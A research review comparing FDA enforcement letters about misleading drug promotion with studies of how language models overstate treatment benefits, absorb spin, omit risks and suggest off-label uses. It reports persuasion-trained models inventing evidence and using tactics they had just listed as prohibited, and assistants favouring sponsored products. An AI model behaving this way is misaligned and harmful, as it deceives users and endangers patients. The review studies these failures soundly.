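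Stronger pressure to persuade has had much larger effects. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) turned historical trials from London's Old Bailey into a game. A small model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, while a second model played a juror and estimated its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the prosecutor went from inventing about one fact per trial to more than six. Training also more than doubled the number of facts that the larger of the two main models invented in a game not used in training, in which a nutritionist advises a patient.

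In the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued about political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The most persuasive prompt told the model to argue with facts and evidence, but it also made the leading models less accurate. With that prompt, 62% of claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. Training reduced accuracy by less. When a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, open models became 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and the accurate share of their claims fell by 2.2 points.

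Falsehood does not seem to make models more persuasive. When Hackenburg's team told a model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion much better, so inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI models with elite debaters. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Limiting them to human speed and message length cut that to about 12 and removed their advantage over the best-prepared debaters.

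The 2026 experiments also show that audiences are a poor check on accuracy. Listeners' sense that a speaker had made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were wrong. But some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so a persuasive model can still be accurate.

A language model trained on approval or sales should make errors that favor the drug, especially where the reader can't check them. These errors would include exaggerated benefits, unsupported details and true statements arranged to mislead. They should persist even when the drug's label is in the conversation, and they should be worse in a system that a company has tuned for sales than in a general chatbot. Companies already measure how well AI copy sells. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes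 an e-commerce system that writes copy from product data and checks it against rules, and reports gains in clicks and sales. Measuring sales is not the same as training on them, but keeping only the copy that sells pushes the copy in the same direction.

### Asking for persuasive copy

A model can write like a marketer without sales training if the user asks it to. A prompt such as "Write an exciting post about Examplin for people with sore hands" gives the model the same goal as a copywriter's brief, but not the copywriter's training in what the FDA allows. The person asking may not know the rules either.

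When Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both a customer and the institution that deployed them, all four kinds of misleading language measured in the study became more common. Unverified claims rose by about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AI-LieDar* (2024) tested models in 60 scenarios where usefulness conflicted with truth, some of which involved selling. Removing the motives for lying raised the truthfulness rate by about 40%. Both studies used models that are now old.

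Newer models still respond to commercial instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) set out to reproduce an experiment in which a majority of 23 leading models, after mild prompting from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. Users could undo the effect almost as easily. The most effective user request the paper tested cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero for two OpenAI models.

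If the request matters this much, the same model should make different errors for different users. A patient who asks a neutral question about Examplin should get fewer flattering claims than a marketer who asks for a campaign. Experiments with neutral questions would then understate the errors in AI-written advertising, while experiments with sales prompts would overstate the errors in ordinary answers to patients.

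### Differences between models and marketers

The most obvious difference from a marketer is that a general chatbot gains nothing if a patient takes Examplin rather than its rival, so there is less reason to expect it to make unsupported superiority claims unless someone asks for them. The company that runs the chatbot may have a stake, however. Google shows ads in its AI search summaries, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the ChatGPT ads as separate units below the answers, and reports finding no publicly documented system that auctions places within the generated text. Anthropic says its chatbot, Claude, will remain ad-free. Paid placement is therefore not yet a good reason to expect slanted drug information in the answers themselves.

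A language model earns no commission, but it also faces no penalty for misleading claims. A marketer who leaves out a boxed warning risks a letter from the FDA and perhaps losing their job. Such consequences can deter a model's developer or operator, but they affect the model's behavior only if someone trains or instructs it to avoid these errors.

A model can also process the whole label every time, whereas a marketer may rely on memory or last year's slides. This helps prevent errors that come from promotional text, but only if someone supplies the label, which a patient typing a question on a phone usually won't do. It helps much less with errors that come from rewards. In Liang's shop, the assistant had the table of features throughout, but after training it still claimed features that the table ruled out, in 68% of cases. Wei's team trained their models to spot invented evidence. The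 models became almost perfect at it, but used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before.

The strongest argument against expecting a model to repeat a marketer's errors is that it can follow an instruction to be accurate and include the risks. The best evidence that this works comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and 22.8% of its main factual claims were false. When a separate experiment instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, 5.9% of its main claims were false. Participants' average increase in belief was also smaller, at 4.6 points on a 100-point scale instead of 11.9. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

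Other experiments are less encouraging. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports a study in which models made false claims about election candidates despite instructions to remain factual, and made more of them when arguing for right-wing candidates. Wei's team gave their models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics, which reduced the unacceptable ones by only 6% and 14% before training. The benefit faded as the models were trained for persuasion. In some cases, the models correctly listed the prohibited tactics in their written reasoning but still used them in their messages. Penalising the tactics during training cut them by more than half, but it also made the models less persuasive than those trained without penalties.

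Instructions may work well when a model's training doesn't conflict with them, and poorly after someone has trained it to persuade. That would explain why Costello's prompt worked on a general model while the effect of Wei's guidance faded. It also fits the finding in *AI-LieDar* that more capable models were easier to steer towards the truth. El and Zou's results are mixed. Their models misrepresented some products despite the instruction to stay true to the description, but the check flagged fewer than 4% of the pitches.

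These experiments mostly tested whether instructions prevent false statements, but many of the FDA's objections are to accurate statements that mislead. A model told to be truthful could write "45% of patients improved on Examplin" without mentioning the placebo group. To prevent this, an instruction would have to say what to include. "State the boxed warning" is easy to follow and to check, while "do not give an exaggerated impression" requires judgement. Instructions should therefore do more to stop models from leaving out risks than from exaggerating benefits.

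### When a letter predicts an AI error

Since the causes can have opposing effects, a plausible cause is not enough to predict an error. A category of objection in the letters predicts an AI error if models and marketers share a cause of the error and researchers have observed models making it. The shared cause gives a reason to expect the error in models and drugs that nobody has tested. The observation guards against a plausible explanation for an error that models don't make.

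Some violations have no cause that marketers and models share. For example, the FDA sometimes objects that a company has not filed its promotional material, and nothing about how a model writes would cause a missed filing. Shortening text can clearly lead both to state a drug's indication incompletely, but we still need to find out whether models leave out the same details. A model asked for sales copy is writing to sell, as a marketer is, so it may also claim that a drug is superior. That cause is much weaker when a patient asks a neutral question, so evidence from one setting would not settle the other.

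Experiments on shops, trials and politics can support the first condition but not the second, because none of them asked a model to describe a drug. Supporting the second requires studies that compare what models write about treatments with the treatments' labels or clinical trials.

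## Do models overstate what a treatment does?

In the letters below about overstated benefits, the companies mostly reported their trial results correctly, but the FDA objected to the conclusions they drew.

### Survival claims with no comparison group

Anktiva treats an early form of bladder cancer that BCG, a bacterial preparation placed in the bladder, has failed to control. The FDA approved it for use with BCG based on a single-arm trial, which has no comparison group. In 2025 the drug's website for health professionals reported 99% "Disease-Specific Overall Survival at 36 Months" from that trial, and said that 84% of the patients who responded to treatment had avoided surgery to remove the bladder.

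The FDA (2025) did not dispute either number but called both "uninterpretable", because without a comparison group nobody can tell whether Anktiva produced them or the disease would have taken the same course anyway. The approval avoided this problem because it rested mainly on complete responses, meaning that doctors could no longer find the cancer. Cancers of this kind seldom vanish untreated, so their disappearance is evidence that the drug works even without a comparison group. Three-year survival is much weaker evidence, because many people with early bladder cancer live that long whatever they take. The 84% also leaves out everyone who did not respond, a weakness the FDA did not mention.

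The same figures were online in January 2026, including on the consumer website, with a footnote advising caution in interpreting them. The FDA (2026) wrote again and rejected the footnote because the trial could not support the claims at all. FDA's March warning letter, *ImmunityBio, Inc* (2026), concerns a commercial and a podcast. In the podcast, Patrick Soon-Shiong, the parent company's executive chairman, said that Anktiva "actually can treat all cancers". The FDA compared such claims with the label. Of 77 patients, 62% had a complete response, and 40% of those responses lasted at least two years, so about 19 patients, or one in four, had a response that long. Researchers had also tested Anktiva without BCG but stopped early for futility. The company replied that the remarks were "aspirational and forward-looking opinions" and that it had never broadcast the commercial, according to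 Fierce Pharma's *ImmunityBio responds to FDA scrutiny over Anktiva promotional claims with new protocols*.

FDA Law Blog's *Déjà Vu* (2025) describes a similar letter about the cancer drug Lytgobi. Lytgobi's website reported that the drug had controlled the disease in 83% of patients, a figure that includes people whose cancer only stayed stable. Some cancers stay stable for a while without treatment, so the FDA objected that a single-arm trial could not show that the drug was responsible. EMJ GOLD's *Promotion of biologics under fire from FDA* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the FDA's centre for biological products sent letters to four more companies about survival claims based on exploratory analyses.

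A trial can also lose its comparison group partway through. Amvuttra treats a heart disease caused by deposits of a misfolded protein, and its website called it "Proven to help people with ATTR-CM live longer", with a 36% lower risk of death over three and a half years. The trial compared the drug with a placebo for three years, then the remaining placebo patients switched to Amvuttra for the last six months. According to Covington, the FDA objected that differences among the patients who chose to continue could have influenced the result. This case seems less clear-cut than Anktiva's, because most of the data came from a randomised comparison and, if the drug works, giving it to the placebo group would tend to narrow the difference.

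### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 people with an advanced cancer all take an invented drug called Samplinib, and their median survival is 18 months, meaning half of them live longer than that. To know whether the drug helped, we would need to know how long the same people would have lived without it. The trial doesn't measure that, so the drug could have lengthened their lives, shortened them or made no difference.

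| Median survival without Samplinib (invented) | Effect of Samplinib on the median |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months longer |
| 18 months | None |
| 22 months | 4 months shorter |

Comparing the trial with old hospital records can overstate the treatment's benefit. Suppose the records show a median survival of 12 months for this cancer. The trial accepted only people who were well enough to travel to a clinic every week, while the records include people who were already bedridden. If the fitter patients in the records had a median of 18 months, the apparent gain of six months came entirely from choosing healthier patients.

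A summary might begin with "Median survival was 18 months among 100 patients who took Samplinib", which is accurate. "Patients on Samplinib live for a median of 18 months" turns a result about 100 people into a prediction about everyone who takes the drug. "Samplinib extends life" goes further, because it means that patients live longer than they would without the drug, and the trial didn't make that comparison. Someone who sees only that last claim can't tell that the evidence for it is missing.

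### Benefits larger than the trials found

A commercial for Austedo XR, which treats the involuntary movements of tardive dyskinesia, showed a man's hands shaking before treatment and perfectly steady afterward as he carried a mug. The FDA compared this with the two trials behind the drug's approval, which scored patients' movements from 0 to 28. Patients started at about 10. After 12 weeks, scores had fallen by 3.3 points on the higher dose and 1.4 on a placebo in one trial, and by 3.0 and 1.6 in the other. The average patient on that dose still scored about 7, and the drug accounted for less than two points of the improvement.

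The commercial showed some of this evidence in on-screen text, with a 33% improvement on the drug and 14% on a placebo, and included the warning "Individual results may vary." The FDA decided that neither the figures nor the warning corrected the impression that symptoms would almost disappear, and it reached the same conclusion about two more commercials for the drug.

The letters about Qelbree, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), follow the same reasoning. In the adult trial, symptom scores started at about 38 and fell by 15.5 points on the drug and 11.7 on a placebo, so the placebo group improved about three quarters as much as the drug group. The commercial showed adults with no remaining symptoms, and the FDA did not think it was enough for the narrator to say that Qelbree "helps make symptoms manageable". In children, scores fell by 16.0 to 17.7 points on the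 drug and 10.9 to 11.7 on a placebo, and the FDA objected to a commercial in which three children's symptoms disappear.

A company can create the same impression in writing by leaving out the word "partial". Niktimvo treats chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body. Its website reported that "75% of people (59 out of 79) experienced a response", but all 59 responses were partial. The site also promised "fast and lasting responses", although the median response lasted 1.9 months before the disease progressed, the patient died or new treatment began. Covington notes that the label also contains a more flattering figure, that 60% of responders kept their response for at least 12 months, but the FDA objected that it left out patients whose disease had progressed. A writer who quotes a label accurately can therefore still mislead readers by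 choosing the wrong measure.

### "Only" claims and quality of life

Nexlizet lowers cholesterol without a statin, the usual type of drug for this. A commercial said the drug contained the only non-statin approved to lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart attack in people who cannot tolerate statins. The FDA pointed out that it had also approved certain PCSK9 inhibitors, another type of cholesterol drug, for both purposes. Those approvals cover people whether or not they tolerate statins. The company has since addressed the violations to the FDA's satisfaction.

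Another company advertised Lucemyra as the only approved non-opioid medicine proven to help with opioid withdrawal, although the FDA had approved other products with the same active ingredient. To check a claim like this, a reviewer must examine the labels of all the competing drugs. The claim can also become false when the FDA approves a competing drug, so a model trained on older text could repeat it after it stops being true.

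Claims about quality of life usually have less evidence behind them. A commercial for Brukinsa, a leukaemia drug, ended with a woman smiling on a mountaintop and the line "See your future clearly again". The FDA read this as a claim that the drug improves patients' quality of life. Patients in the drug's trials had filled in questionnaires about how they felt, but they knew which drug they were taking, which can affect the answers. The researchers also had not decided in advance which difference to test for, or corrected for making many comparisons, some of which will look favourable by chance.

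Rahimian, Pelc and colleagues, in *Characteristics of FDA Letters Citing Regulatory Violations Involving Patient-Reported Outcomes, 1997-2025*, found 82 claims about outcomes that patients report themselves, 59 of them about quality of life. Of the 82 claims, 51 had no supporting evidence, 25 relied on studies that were not adequate and well controlled, and only six misreported results.

### How far models stretch a finding

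The largest test of whether models do something similar is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. It covers 4,900 summaries from ten models, all from March 2025 or earlier. Of these, 4,300 summarize 200 abstracts, half from general science journals such as *Nature* and half from medical journals such as *The Lancet*. The other 600 summarize full medical articles.

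Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can claim more than its source. It can drop the number or group of people studied, so that "62% of participants improved" becomes "the drug improves symptoms". It can move a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a finding into a recommendation. They called a conclusion generalised if it had any of these features. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% had generalised conclusions. The table shows the share for each model's summaries of the same abstracts.

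| Model | Asked only for a summary | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

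None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts in the main analysis, while Llama 3.3 broadened most of the abstracts' conclusions. Most errors made the conclusions broader. When asked only for a summary, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 conclusions and narrowed three.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across all the summaries of abstracts (odds ratio 1.9, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this.

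A model could write "the drug improves symptoms" and still follow an instruction to be truthful, because most people would not call that sentence inaccurate. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the experiment by Costello's team, in which such an instruction sharply reduced false claims. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers have their systems report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. They found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower when they set temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to zero. Most chatbot users cannot change that setting.

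Human experts did better than models at summarising full articles. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where doctors summarise new research for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Journal Watch is a high standard, and its writers have little reason to exaggerate, so the comparison does not show that models are worse than press officers or marketers.

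These percentages are not rates of misleading claims either. The measure depends on wording, and a present-tense general statement is often justified. FDA labels routinely use such statements, as in "Examplin is indicated for adults with rheumatoid arthritis". Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original text and did not judge whether the broader conclusion was true. Their measure also counts generalisations that don't make anything look better. For example, one summary turned a result about coffee and irregular heartbeats into a present-tense claim that coffee has no significant effect.

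Some of their examples would nevertheless trouble an FDA reviewer. One article reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, most of whom were taking other treatment, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the placebo comparison, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index. Another abstract concluded that a procedure for patients at risk of losing a leg was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek's summary called the procedure effective and said it had "significant benefits in amputation-free survival". The trial had no control group, so this is the same error as in the Anktiva letters, though about a procedure rather than a drug.

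Models may also be poor judges of such wording. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that language models consistently rated general scientific claims more highly than laypeople did. If so, asking a model to check its own summary for overgeneralisation may not help much.

### Whether models fall for spin

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad a claim was, not how favourable it was to the treatment. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested favourability directly. It used the abstracts of 30 cancer trials in which the treatment had not done significantly better on any main outcome. The abstracts nonetheless described the results favourably, a practice known as spin. Earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract, of about the same length, and replaced the names of the drugs with labels such as "treatment A".

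One of the originals concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the neutral version concluded that it was not more effective. The estimated rate at which the cancer progressed was 8% lower on treatment A, but the confidence interval ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The trial had not ruled out that treatment A was somewhat worse, so the data did not support "at least as effective".

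Yun's team asked 22 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the spun abstracts 3.38 points higher than the neutral ones. When clinicians and cancer researchers answered the same question in the earlier study, the difference was only 0.71 points. All 22 models were more affected than the experts, though these models are all old now.

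When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that were right more than 80% of the time were more affected by spin than the experts were.

The models also carried spin into their summaries. All 22 wrote plain-language versions of the abstracts for a reader about ten years old, and three models then rated the treatment from those summaries alone. They rated it between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract, about the same difference as when they rated the abstracts themselves. No people rated the summaries, though, and the size of the difference depended mostly on which model did the rating. Yun's team could not tell whether the models had added spin of their own.

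When the prompt asked the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment, the average difference between their ratings of spun and neutral abstracts fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. In one of the trials, a test added to a standard cervical examination had not detected significantly more disease, but the spun abstract emphasised a favourable result from a subgroup. GPT-4o Mini rated the spun version 7 and the neutral version 3. After checking for spin, it rated them 4 and 2.

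The effect was smaller outside the 30 cancer trials. Yun's team had GPT-4o write neutral versions of 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The average difference between versions was 1.99 points, and the prompt that asked for a check first reduced it by less than it had for the cancer trials. GPT-4o may have left in some of the spin, making the difference look too small. This test had no human comparison, so the claim that models are more gullible than experts is based only on the cancer trials.

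### Unsupported claims in trial summaries

Abstracts already contain an author's interpretation. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, avoided most of that interpretation by giving models the records of 200 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry. Of these trials, 146 were on cancer and the rest on mental health or type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized every trial once for clinicians, once for patients and once for insurers, producing 1,800 summaries in all. Williams prompted them to use only the record and to acknowledge missing data instead of guessing.

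A single annotator scored a sample of 51 on six measures, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average score, 1.55, was for unsupported claims, meaning claims that went beyond the trial's data. Accuracy of facts and numbers was next lowest at 2.29. Selective reporting scored 2.71, so the annotator found little tendency to pick out favourable results.

Williams names unsupported claims as the main failure in all three models, but the only evidence for this is one person's judgement of 51 summaries. A program scored the 1,800 summaries by estimating whether the trial record supports each sentence, but its scores had essentially no correlation (r = -0.06) with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims. Williams's explanation is that a plausible sentence can score normally if nothing in the record contradicts it. Giving the models related research abstracts raised the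 program's scores by only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and there is no evidence that it reduced unsupported claims.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only model in these three studies that was released in 2026. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models were mostly worse than older ones, but their newest model dates from early 2025, so their results can't show whether the trend continued or whether current models have fixed the problem. Williams's results suggest that at least one kind of overstatement was still common in 2026, even with the temperature at zero and an explicit instruction not to add anything.

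### Which of these errors appear in the letters

The table matches the errors that researchers observed with the closest objection in the letters.

| Error in models' text | Evidence | Closest objection by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a treatment with a benefit that a single-arm trial cannot show | One published example in Peters and Chin-Yee | Survival claims for Anktiva and Lytgobi |
| Leaving out the size, duration or limits of a benefit | Examples in Peters and Chin-Yee | "Response" claims for Niktimvo |
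| Presenting an unsuccessful trial as favourable | Yun and colleagues | Survival claims from exploratory analyses |
| Adding claims that the trial does not support | Williams | Quality-of-life claims without evidence |
| Stating a result in general terms or the present tense | Peters and Chin-Yee | None for the wording alone |
| Getting a trial's numbers wrong | Williams | None in these letters |

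The match is strongest for spin, because Yun's team measured it across many models and compared the models with human experts. The match is much weaker for single-arm trials. One example shows that a model can make the error, but nobody in these studies counted how often models do, and a summary could score high for overgeneralisation without making any claim about survival.

Williams's unsupported claims only partly match those in the FDA's letters, because the annotator checked each summary against a trial record, while the FDA checks promotion against the label and other evidence. Williams mentions a model adding a drug's mechanism of action. The mechanism may be missing from the record but correct according to the label, so adding it would make the summary unfaithful but not necessarily misleading as promotion. It could become misleading if the mechanism suggested an unproven benefit,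 as the FDA alleged when videos for the cancer treatment Photofrin promised a boost to "anti-tumor immunity".

Wrong numbers may be rare in the letters because companies check figures against their sources before release, and a reviewer can easily spot a mismatch. A chatbot's answer to a patient usually gets no such check, so the letters are of little use for predicting this error in chatbots.

These studies did not test "only" claims, quality-of-life claims or suggestions that symptoms will disappear completely, all of which appear in the letters. All three teams supplied the source and asked for neutral summaries, which is very different from asking for an advertisement or asking a chatbot a question without giving it a source. The "only" claims would be the easiest to test. Researchers could ask a model whether a drug is the only one approved for its use, then check the answer against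 the labels of rival drugs.

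## Do models leave out risks and limits of use?

A company can mislead people about a drug's risks without publishing a false sentence. It can leave the risks out, make them sound trivial, or describe the approved use so loosely that the wrong patients think the drug is for them. The FDA treats these as separate faults. Researchers have looked for some of them in chatbots' answers, but have seldom compared the answers with a drug's label.

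### Benefits without risks

Late in 2026 the FDA sent Arcutis Biotherapeutics an untitled letter about a *Good Morning America* segment featuring the gymnast Simone Biles, a company spokesperson. Biles discussed her use of the company's skin treatment, Zoryve, and its benefits without mentioning the risks, according to RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*. The FDA has approved Zoryve cream for plaque psoriasis in patients as young as two. Because Biles was speaking for the company, the segment had to give the drug's most significant risks, as a brochure would. Leaving them out could make the segment misleading even if everything she said was true.

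In 2018 a doctor whom the manufacturer paid as a spokesperson discussed Eskata, a treatment for raised skin growths called seborrheic keratoses, on *The View*. The video left out warnings about serious eye disorders and severe skin reactions. The FDA objected that the omission "creates a misleading impression about the drug's safety" (RAPS, 2019). Viewers who hear only good things about a drug tend to assume it is safe. The FDA made a similar objection in 2022 to a morning-show video about the psoriasis lotion Duobrii (Al-Faruque, 2022, *FDA knocks Bausch for misleading promotion of psoriasis drug on Lifetime show*).

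A chatbot conversation is more like an interview than a brochure, because the question shapes the answer. If the host asks how a drug is working, the guest will naturally talk about its benefits. Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models*, put almost the same question to four models. They asked about the ten cancer drugs approved by the FDA between 2019 and 2022 on which Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, spent the most in 2022. FDA reviewers had recorded 38 uncertainties about the trials behind these drugs. For nine of the ten, the reviewers were unsure how widely the results applied. Other uncertainties concerned biased measurement of outcomes and the use of single-arm trials.

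The researchers asked each model how well the drug worked for the patient's condition. In a second prompt, they asked whether anything was uncertain about how well it worked. The table shows how many of the 38 uncertainties each model mentioned.

| Model | Asked how well the drug works | Asked whether anything is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 (11%) | 8 (21%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 (8%) | 5 (13%) |
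| Llama 3.1 | 3 (8%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (5%) | 5 (13%) |

Asking the models directly roughly doubled the average, but even GPT-4 missed 30 of the 38. Most of the models gave similar, vague uncertainties for every drug, so a patient would have learned little about her own.

This test is stricter than the FDA is with companies, because OPDP does not expect an advertisement to list every doubt a reviewer recorded. Many of the uncertainties also concern the quality of the evidence, so the results don't show how often models leave out a boxed warning or a contraindication. Some of the uncertainties do matter to OPDP, which objected to the survival claims for Anktiva solely because there was no comparison group. The four models are now old, and newer ones with web access might find the FDA's reviews, but only if they search for them.

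### Risks that sound minor

Weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy and Zepbound imitate a natural hormone called GLP-1. In March 2024 ABC showed a 42-minute special about them, presented by Oprah Winfrey. Two doctors who were paid consultants to drug companies answered questions on the programme, and 18 months later the FDA held Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly responsible for what the doctors had said. The FDA raised nearly the same objections in both warning letters, *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2025) and *Eli Lilly and Company* (2025).

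The programme did discuss side effects for about four minutes near the end. One of the consultants, Amanda Velazquez, explained that doctors do not prescribe the drugs to anyone with a history of medullary thyroid cancer. Nobody mentioned MEN 2, an inherited condition that is also a contraindication and appears in the same boxed warning. The programme also left out kidney injury, severe allergic reactions and several other warnings.

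The FDA objected just as strongly to reassurance about risks. One guest had stopped treatment after becoming very nauseous and vomiting blood. When Winfrey asked about side effects, Velazquez said they had "gotten overhyped" and were "mild to moderate in the research studies". The FDA compared this with Wegovy's label. In adult trials, 73% of patients on Wegovy and 47% on a placebo reported stomach or bowel reactions. The reactions were severe in 4.1% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on the placebo, and they led 4.3% and 0.7% to stop treatment permanently.

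Velazquez's statement seems nearly accurate given these figures. Only about one in 18 of the Wegovy patients who had such reactions had severe ones, so "mostly mild to moderate" would have been fair. Omitting "mostly" mattered more because she was answering a question about a patient who had become seriously ill.

The FDA's objection to Velazquez's remarks on thyroid cancer is easier to dispute. She said pancreatitis, gallbladder complications and thyroid cancer had "really not been shown in human studies" to result from the drugs. She was wrong about pancreatitis, since the label reports cases in patients on these drugs, some of them fatal, and about gallbladder complications, which put some trial patients in hospital. But the FDA acknowledged that current data neither establish nor rule out that the drugs cause medullary thyroid cancer. It called her remark misleading anyway, because every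 drug in the class carries a boxed warning about the risk.

A chatbot that drew on the published studies could easily give the same answer about thyroid cancer. That answer would play down a boxed warning but be roughly right about the evidence, so anyone who scores chatbots against the label will have to decide how to count it. The safest answer would include both that the FDA requires its strongest warning and that nobody yet knows whether the drugs cause the cancer in people.

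There is little evidence on how often models play down risks. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit of the tone and content of chatbots' answers. In February 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance.

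Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. The chatbots answered nearly everything confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two questions. Answers to open-ended questions were much worse than answers to questions with a fixed answer, and made up 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic ones. That is worrying because patients often ask open-ended questions.

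The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation and bad advice, which they acknowledge may have made problems look more common. They also chose subjects already prone to misinformation, so the 50% doesn't estimate how often chatbots mislead people about medicines. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, where there is often no FDA-approved label to check an answer against. The audit supports the view that chatbots often sound surer than they should. To find out whether they play down drug risks, researchers would have to ask about particular side effects and compare the wording of the answers with the label's figures.

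### Uses broader than the label

One approved use of Pfizer's cancer drug Adcetris is for adults with certain T-cell lymphomas, which are cancers of the immune system. Patients must be previously untreated, must have systemic anaplastic large cell lymphoma or another peripheral T-cell lymphoma that carries a protein called CD30, and must take Adcetris with three other drugs. Three Facebook video advertisements addressed a wider group, with lines such as "Recently diagnosed with T-cell lymphoma?"

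In April 2026 the FDA objected that these lines suggested Adcetris was for T-cell lymphoma in general. All three advertisements also said, more carefully, that the drug was approved with the three companion drugs for "certain previously untreated CD30-expressing peripheral T-cell lymphomas". This is close to the label, but the FDA objected to it too, because patients cannot tell from "certain" which subtypes are included. The full indication appeared at the bottom of each advertisement, after the safety information, and the FDA did not think this was enough to correct the impression.

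The same advertisements left out the warning that patients must not take Adcetris with bleomycin, another cancer drug, because the combination can damage the lungs. They also left out that some patients had died from infections, skin reactions and high blood sugar. Deaths are particularly easy to leave out of a summary, because "serious infections" sounds complete without them. The FDA closed the case three weeks after sending the letter.

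Pfizer named the companion drugs, but a patient brochure for another cancer drug, Alymsys, left out some of its companion drugs, according to Eglovitch (2026), *FDA continues its crackdown on drug advertising with three untitled letters*. The FDA objected that the brochure made Alymsys seem suitable for several cancers in general, or for use on its own. The brochure gave the limitations of use on page four, away from the information about the colorectal cancer they applied to.

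The closest test of models concerns drugs suggested for entirely unapproved uses. In *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, Lopez-Martinez (2024) tested Claude 3 Sonnet as a shopping assistant. He put each of 143 known unapproved uses of 35 medicines into 100 question templates, making 14,300 questions. The model received the medicine's label with each question. A program then compared the diseases in each answer with the approved indications to judge whether the answer recommended the medicine for an unapproved use.

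The program flagged 15.4% of the answers, covering 33 of the 35 medicines. Examples included the antipsychotic quetiapine for insomnia and the blood pressure drug prazosin for nightmares in post-traumatic stress disorder. Human reviewers checked 2,000 answers and found that about 86% of the flags were correct and that the program caught about 80% of the real cases. Allowing for both kinds of error, the true share was about 16%.

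The model had the label each time, but a label lists approved uses and usually doesn't list unapproved ones, so nothing in it would contradict a claim about insomnia. The model could have learned these unapproved uses from medical articles and online discussions. Every question concerned a known unapproved use, so the share would presumably be much lower for ordinary questions.

Some of the flagged answers may also have been good medical information. Lopez-Martinez notes that up to a fifth of prescriptions are for unapproved uses, which doctors are free to prescribe for. A patient taking prazosin for nightmares might want to know that doctors commonly prescribe it for them. The important omission would be failing to say that the FDA has not approved this use, but the program did not check whether the answers said so.

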